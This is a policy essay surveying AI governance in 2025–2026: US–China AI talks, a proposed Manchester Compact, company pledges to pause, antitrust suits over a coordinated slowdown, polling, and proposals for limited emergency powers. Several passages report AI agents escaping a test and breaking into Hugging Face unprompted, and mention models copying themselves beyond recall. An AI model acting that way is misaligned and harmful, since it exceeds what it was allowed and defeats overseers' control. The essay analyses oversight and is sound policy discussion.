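Campaigners wanted much more. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, ten of them Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things no AI system should do. A month later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of 2023, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any such red lines, and no major power had adopted the ban.

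### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest models, so a limit that left out either country would achieve little. Officials from the two countries held one formal meeting on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little else followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the main aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which both governments see as a threat.

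In September the two presidents met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Trump told reporters the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). Two days before the next summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said who would staff the channel. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*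 (2026)).

At the third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi made a promise about the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying first that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and the Chinese one, in which Xi says more generally that AI should remain under human control.

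These are different promises, and the word "involve" is weak, since it would cover an officer who approves a machine's list of targets after ten seconds. Neither side has described any way to check on the other. The agreement also required little sacrifice, since neither government is known to want a machine to start a war. In that respect it is more like Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons than the Baruch Plan. The word "major" may leave room for the autonomous weapons over which the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic. Still, like the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, the promise would restrain the armed forces of both powers if they kept it.

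Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent saw no contradiction, because an agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He is partly right, since a government benefits when its rival warns it about an escaped model, whoever is ahead. But a limit on how capable models may become would take away the lead that Bessent wants American companies to keep. The two governments have not reported any talks about such a limit.

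### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has made the most ambitious recent proposal from a head of government. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", after which it might improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* reports his call for nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control of AI systems. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies for 2027, and Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

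- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, for instance in medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham relied on a letter in which the AI Security Institute said AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though the institute remained "highly uncertain". The institute also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

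Burnham described a danger to everyone, as a macrosecuritising move would, but the tools he asked for belong to ordinary risk management. The guardrails include no penalty and do not specify who could stop a developer that ignored them. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, leaders would agree the compact on 27–28 November 2027. That is slow for a tipping point, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. In the meantime, he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised that the institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

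The United States is the main obstacle to joint restraint. A White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Politico's sources in and around the British government talk of a "coalition of the willing" and expect no big move in Miami, but few of them know what form the compact will take (relayed in Greek by enikos.gr, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*).

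A coalition without the two leading powers would mostly bind countries that do not build the strongest models. It could still have some influence if its members required models to pass a common test before companies could sell them there, since developers want those customers. Nobody has said that the compact will work this way.

### Rules written by those who hold the technology

Governments outside the leading group have long complained about who writes the rules. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives, including Bletchley and Seoul.

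Many of these governments do want rules. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact with effective human oversight and a ban on using AI for crime and terrorism. But he also wanted technology to follow open-source models rather than "exclusive" ones. At a separate meeting with Brazil and South Africa, he pointed out that none of the three has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council (Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*). India made a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Indian officials called it "nuclear apartheid", and India never joined.

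The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 caused "a major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI, because one government had cut off their access overnight, Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. China has tried to speak for those who are excluded. When American company heads endorsed a joint slowdown in September, the state newspaper China Daily called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But China is itself one of the powers that hold the technology, and it has its own reasons to dislike a slowdown designed by its competitors.

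The complaint about procedure is hard to answer, since an escaped model could do as much damage in Lagos as in London, and Nigerians have had no say in what counts as an acceptable risk. It is weaker as an argument against limits. Very few countries could train a frontier model soon, so the rest would lose little for now from a ban on the most dangerous ones. They would lose more if the limits covered open-weight models, which are the only strong models a foreign government cannot take away from them, but also the only ones nobody can recall. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar problem by promising help with civilian nuclear power. An AI agreement would probably need to offer something comparable, such as guaranteed access to safe models and a vote on what the limits are.

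### Company promises to pause

Anthropic made the best-known company promise of restraint in September 2023, when it published a policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote policies that left more room for judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

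Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. His description of a race is reasonable, but competitors had been racing in 2023 too, and the commitment was valuable only because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult.

In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)). In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

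In the same month, OpenAI paused a major form of training, slowed its other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal risks by the law firm Holland & Knight. It did so after about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. This was probably the clearest emergency measure anyone took against an AI danger in these years. OpenAI imposed it on itself and decided when to end it, and by September it was announcing Astra.

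On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down together until safety research could catch up. He wanted companies to align and test their strongest models before releasing them or using them to train successors. As a first step, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been discussing safety for several weeks. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the talks covered an industry body to set standards.

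The accord these companies signed at the White House on 29 September provides for audits but not for any slowdown. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it prescribes no common auditor or testing method. Each company could therefore meet a standard of its own choosing.

In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to The Next Web and the Center. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so the signatures show widespread distrust of Anthropic but not agreement on what it should do. The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair, because a company can sensibly refuse to stop alone and still offer to stop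 with others. However, Anthropic's broken promise gives others less reason to believe such an offer.

### Restraint or cartel?

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer accepts the threat but disputes the companies' right to deal with it among themselves, saying that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

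Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, because their customers then pay more or get worse products. Suppose four companies each plan to spend $10 billion on a better model this year, but agree to wait until next year. Each postpones the expense, and none loses subscribers, since no rival has anything better to offer. The subscribers pay the same price for an older model. These effects would be the same whether the directors feared a catastrophe or wanted an easier year.

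A good motive is a weak defence for restraining competition in American courts. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule under which engineers refused to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors may not restrain competition on the ground that competition itself is dangerous. Joint research has partial legal protection, but the law firm Holland & Knight considers this insufficient to cover an agreement on the pace of AI development.

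Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for a waiver (Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The proposal has reportedly become part of the annual defence bill (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). As described, it would let one company warn another about an escaped model, but would not let them agree on a release date for the next model.

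Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest AI developers (PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

Since motives are hard to prove, the terms of an agreement are better evidence of what it is for.

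| | Restraint | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies stop | Training or using models above a stated level of danger | Improving their products in general |
| What ends it | A safety test that outsiders can confirm | A decision by the companies |
| Who checks | Independent evaluators and a public authority | The companies |
| Who may join | Any developer, on published terms | Those who wrote the terms |
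| Price and safety research | Competition continues | Competition stops there too |

Safety research belongs in the last row because an agreement that discouraged AI companies from competing on safety would slow that research. In a similar case in 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay devices that reduced smog.

Amodei's proposal would make checking effective because the evaluators would be independent and inside the company. It also covers models used to build successors, so a company could not avoid the rules by keeping its best model for itself. But it gives Chinese companies little reason to join, because the essay discussed slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. No public authority would supervise the bargain unless Congress created one. Stan (2026) observes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint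 is built from the companies' public statements. This is a weakness because those statements show that four rivals liked the idea of slowing down, but not that any of them has slowed down because of an agreement.

### What the public accepts

Most Americans support limits on AI, though the level of support depends heavily on the question. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults and found that 51 per cent favoured a pause on some AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. When it asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. Many people seem to have wanted a pause for reasons other than extinction, such as jobs or fraud.

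In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and waiting for proof of safety is hard to object to when the question includes no drawbacks.

Gallup's question that spring was better because it included a trade-off. Gallup asked roughly 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty per cent said yes, and 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible. However, keeping rules for data security is a much weaker measure than halting training.

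The global audience is less worried about AI than the American public. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34 per cent across all the countries and 16 per cent in South Korea. The survey did not include China. All of these surveys came before the escapes of July 2026, so concern may well have grown since.

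Public support has not been enough to produce a joint limit on frontier AI. The enabling audience for such a limit is mainly the American and Chinese leaderships. Xi has endorsed human control of AI in general terms, while Trump has rejected both the idea that AI is a threat and calls to slow its development.

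## Proposals for emergency authority with built-in limits

No joint limit on frontier AI is in sight, so the next report of a dangerous model will probably reach a single government that has to decide quickly. This happened in June 2026, when a report from Amazon led to the Commerce Department order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days. Several writers have proposed what officials may do in an emergency and what should limit them, while others would keep AI out of emergency politics.

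### Floyd's conditions for a just emergency

Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, borrows from the just war tradition, which for centuries has tried to limit when and how states fight. She thinks securitisation needs similar limits because it too involves acts that most reasonable people would ordinarily reject. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, sets out five conditions for starting:

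- A real threat is likely enough to destroy, or change the essential character of, a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individual people.
- Whatever needs protection deserves it. A government qualifies only if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
- Those who act sincerely mean to protect it.
- The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
- Emergency action has a better chance of success than less harmful options.

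During the emergency, the measures should address only that threat, cause no more harm than necessary to work, and respect certain human rights. Officials must end them when the threat is gone, or immediately if the emergency was unjust from the start. Preferably, they should also publicly announce the end and repair some of the damage, so that the emergency does not return.

Floyd holds that emergency action becomes a duty only after milder measures have failed, but in *When is securitization morally required* she waives this rule where the evidence already shows that such measures cannot work. For example, a state under missile attack need not try diplomacy first.

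The June order might have met the first condition, since Fable threatened people's lives if it really was a working cyberweapon that could shut down hospitals. Whether the order met the fifth condition depends on whether Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw, which the two sides dispute. The order fails more clearly on conduct, because it covered far more people than the threat did.

Ian Loader, a criminologist who replied to Floyd, doubts that officials in the middle of a crisis have time for such questions, or will admit that they are securitising anything. Commerce, for instance, had only imposed a licence requirement. Floyd answers that there is often more time than people suppose. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first advice to stay at home with coronavirus symptoms and a legally binding lockdown. She also hopes that voters will learn to use her conditions against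 their leaders, as she says in *The Morality of Security* that many used just war ideas to criticise the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those critics did not stop the invasion. Her theory would probably have changed nothing on 12 June, but it would have given Congress good questions to ask Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, afterwards.

Fiona de Londras, a law professor, found a larger gap in Floyd's theory, which covers only exceptional measures. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law to stop terrorist financing. Those changes were permanent, so there was no emergency to end. Floyd accepted the point and suggested that a theory for lasting measures would put more weight on procedure and public consent. In the June episode, Floyd's conditions apply to the 18-day order, but much less well to Anthropic's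 open-ended promise to let officials test future models.

### Cato's rules for governors

The Cato Institute wants to change the law before an AI emergency happens. It cites a recent poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. It fears that officials will claim emergency powers before there is any emergency. Many state laws let a governor declare a disaster over almost any "man-made" event and then suspend regulations, restrict movement or take over private property.

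Cato proposes four reforms to governors' emergency powers over AI. Before declaring an emergency, a governor would need objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's warning that no outsider had examined would not be enough. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would then run for a fixed term, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones.

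These rules would not have applied to the June order, which came from a federal department and declared no emergency. If Congress had extended them to Commerce, Amazon's report would not have been enough by itself, because no independent body had confirmed the finding. If officials had acted at once and sought approval later, the order would have lapsed on 26 June, and Fable would have returned four days earlier than it did, unless Congress voted to approve the order. Members of Congress would have had to say publicly whether they believed the evidence.

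The biggest weakness of these proposals is that their limits apply only when somebody declares an emergency. An official who finds a declaration too troublesome can use another law instead, as Michigan's health department did during the pandemic, or impose a licence requirement.

### Rasser's review agency

Rasser says that in June Washington lacked both somebody able to judge Amazon's report and a law defining what officials could do about it. Without an evaluator, officials act on untested claims, and even with a good one, they resort to export controls if they have no such law. Rasser argues that Congress should supply both, and such a law would also be easier to defend in court, because in February the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers.

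The new agency would grow out of the existing American testing centre and review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a credible report of an acute danger came in later, it would have 72 hours to check the report and could then issue a temporary order. Outsiders would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to explain itself in writing within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and courts could review it. The remedy would depend on the danger:

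| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way past the filters | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

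Amazon's report would have gone to the agency around June 11. The agency would already have had Fable's pre-release test results, so its staff would have needed to check only one claim, not the whole model. By June 14 they could have known whether the method gave users anything they could not get from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If it did not, Anthropic would have repaired the filters while its customers kept working. If it did, Fable would have gone offline two days later than it did, this time with a reason that Anthropic could contest.

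The timetable alone would not have shortened the shutdown, because the written decision could have come as late as mid-July, about two weeks after Lutnick actually lifted the controls. Most of the improvement would have come from the milder remedies and the written record.

Critics expect the industry to capture such an agency, or the president to control it. Rasser replies that June already looked like capture, because a private report from one chief executive to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown. The proposed safeguards include fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, a waiting period before they may join a company, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. Congress would also have to renew the agency's mandate periodically. Rasser cites a proposed budget of $100 million a year, whereas the present centre, which has about 30 staff,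 has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024.

This is the most complete of the proposals, but fixed terms protect an agency only while presidents respect them. A review before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are warier of new institutions. They would avoid any regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. They want the government to decide in advance how much automation of AI research would be too dangerous, and then to give companies incentives to shift resources to safer work if they cross that threshold. The threshold would not have helped with Fable's filters, but it would address models used only inside a company.

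### Leicht's division of powers

Anton Leicht thinks it is too late to argue about whether AI should become a security matter, a position he calls "optimistic fatalism" in *Locked Down*. States have long taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence, such as tanks and missiles. They failed to control the printing press because nobody was strong enough to stop it, and encryption because it was so hard to pin down. AI depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the goodwill of governments, so a state can take control of it fairly easily. The state could then use the best AI to watch chips and rival developers, which might make its control permanent.

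Security officials will also keep asking questions that companies cannot answer to their satisfaction, such as whether someone will get past the filters on a model offered to every paying customer. An honest engineer would say that this probably won't happen often, and Leicht expects that answer to reassure neither an intelligence officer nor a frightened politician. The result is the informal arrangement of 2026, in which officials ask to be involved and companies agree, though no law requires it.

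Some security measures are worth having because the dangers are real. Leicht wants to divide the new powers between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and third parties. On 12 June, this could have required Commerce to get confirmation of the flaw from a second agency, inform Congress, and show the evidence to an outside researcher.

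The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would do a little of this. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*, it would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have 48 hours to tell Congress. With the bill in force, members might have learned of the flaw within days, but they could not have overruled Lutnick without passing a law.

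Dividing power restrains its use only if those who hold it have different interests. The Treasury, Commerce and the White House all took part in the June decision, and all answered to the same president. Dividing authority among agencies would therefore have restrained the government much less than requiring a vote in Congress or giving an outside evaluator the right to publish its findings.

### A duty to protect the companies

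In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The Institute for Progress gives two economic reasons. First, a company bears only part of the harm if its systems are compromised. If a foreign state hides a back door in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind competitors that do not.

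This is a good case for public money and public standards, but it would have made little difference in June. Amazon's researchers used prompts, and better protection against spies does not stop customers from entering them. A standing relationship might have helped, since officials and Anthropic's security staff would have known each other and had an agreed way to pass on a report.

The risk is that officials who guard a laboratory will want to vet its staff, limit its visitors and control what it publishes. The June order briefly shut out Anthropic's foreign engineers, and a permanent duty to protect the company could become a reason to keep them out for good. The law would need a limit like the one on the police, who protect banks without deciding who gets a loan. It could give officials powers over locks, networks and background checks, but not over which models a company releases.

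### AI in ordinary politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells propose managing AI as a lasting risk and eventually returning it to ordinary politics, where legislators weigh safety against other goods. They admit that risk management can make insecurity feel permanent and teach people to watch their own behaviour. They also concede that governments probably could not register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability without first securitising AI.

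In June, ordinary politics would have meant treating Fable as a faulty product. Such treatment can be fast and severe. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator used powers Congress had given it long before to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes and keep it out of service for twenty months. An agency like Rasser's would work similarly once it was established. The weak point of this approach is building such a procedure for AI, because Congress has been slow to pass laws on frontier models.

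Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that AI is a technology like others and that governments should reduce uncertainty about it and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. Even so, Narayanan told *Persuasion* in 2026 that individuals, businesses and governments should all take the technology seriously.

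If hospitals and water companies had been ready for AI-assisted attacks, a gap in Fable's filters would have mattered much less, and officials could have left the model running. But resilience takes years to build, so officials who receive an urgent warning can rely only on the defences already in place.

### Does the "normal technology" view survive 2026?

Part of the view is a forecast, and the year's evidence on it is mixed. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, and that preparation for catastrophic risks needs work but is "on track". Even the critic oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the view is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. New AI abilities do not disprove the forecast, because it is about how slowly people and organisations change their habits.

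AI can, however, be dangerous before it is widely adopted. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being told to, during a single test at one company. Fist and colleagues report that AI's capabilities in cybersecurity are doubling every five months, which is more than fivefold growth in a year. The preparations are hard to call "on track" when attackers' tools improve so much faster than the systems they target, such as the computers in most hospitals.

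Narayanan and Kapoor's policy has held up better, and they have refined it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 update from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The update says policymakers can invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions" that are more burdensome and less effective, such as trying to stop the spread of AI. Such controls depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience puts defences in many places. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments neglect resilience because it requires better everyday policymaking, which is hard in a sluggish federal government, and because demands on a few AI companies are easier to justify than demands on society at large.

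Firefox provides some evidence for these proposals. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla and Cloudflare could make these repairs before attackers had the same tool because Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public, a brittle chokepoint that still lasted long enough to be useful.

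Restricted access and resilience can therefore work together, at least for software; biology is harder to defend. Most of the money is still better spent on resilience, but that is a poor reason to have no emergency powers at all. The update partly recognises this when it predicts that neglect will lead to extraordinary measures.

### The proposals compared

Leicht's entries apply his principle to an order like the one in June. The last row describes Narayanan and Kapoor's policy when it works, with strong defences already in place.

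| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Appeal | Expiry | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floyd | A real and likely threat to survival | Anyone able to securitise | Reason to think emergency action will work best | Public criticism | When the threat is gone | Nobody enforces it |
| Cato Institute | A verified AI incident | The governor, then the legislature | An independent technical finding | A vote in the legislature | About 14 days without a vote, then a fixed term | Officials can avoid declaring an emergency |
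| Rasser | A credible, acute threat | A new federal agency | A validated finding and written reasons | The courts | When the agency misses a deadline | A president may ignore its independence |
| Leicht | A visible danger to the state | Several agencies, Congress and outsiders | Confirmation from a second body | Objection by any of them | Needs a separate rule | They may share the same interests |
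| Feldman and colleagues | A standing danger to AI companies | The federal government | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure | None, since the duty is permanent | Protection can become control |
| Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells | A lasting risk | Legislators and regulators | Open, standardised assessment | Courts and elections | When legislators change the rules | Slow to set up |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None, because defences come first | Many institutions | Research that reduces uncertainty | Ordinary politics | None needed | No help where defences are missing |

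### When the evidence is secret

Officials sometimes have good reason to hide evidence. Criminals could have used a working attack on Fable until Anthropic repaired the filters. That risk did not justify hiding the attack from Anthropic, which needed the details to fix them. An outside evaluator could also have checked the details in private, and Commerce could have published its reasons once the flaw was fixed.

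Challenging the government's evidence is much harder when it comes from a spy or an intercepted message and disclosing it would expose the source. A judge can review the evidence without the company present, but then hears only the government's side. A lawyer with a security clearance can argue for the company, but may not be allowed to ask its engineers whether the government's claim makes technical sense. The independent experts Cato and Rasser rely on would also need clearances, which the government could revoke.

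Rasser would require an unclassified finding in every case, which at least makes officials commit themselves in public, although the summary could still omit the crucial fact. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", but with this kind of secret, nobody has found a way to avoid placing some trust in the people who have read the file.

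### When the danger is faster than the review

Suppose officials receive ten alarming reports a year, one of them true, and each takes three days to check. If they suspend the model whenever a report arrives, customers lose 30 days of service, 27 of them to false alarms. If they wait for the check, false alarms don't interrupt service, but the real danger continues for three days. Waiting is clearly better when a similar model is available elsewhere. It may be disastrous when the model can help somebody make a new pathogen, because the instructions could spread across the internet by the second day.

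Congress could allow immediate shutdowns for a short list of such dangers, with each order lapsing after 72 hours unless independent experts confirmed the report. The law would also need to require new evidence at each renewal, as Cato demands, or officials could keep extending a shutdown by claiming to have found another flaw. Some shutdowns would still prove needless, and companies would reasonably ask who should pay for them.

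An order to a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, or stop a model that has copied itself onto somebody else's computers. It may also come too late for an accident inside the company. OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner in July, and it was much closer to the problem than any regulator. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require frontier companies to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models, but somebody at the company would still have to notice the problem in time.
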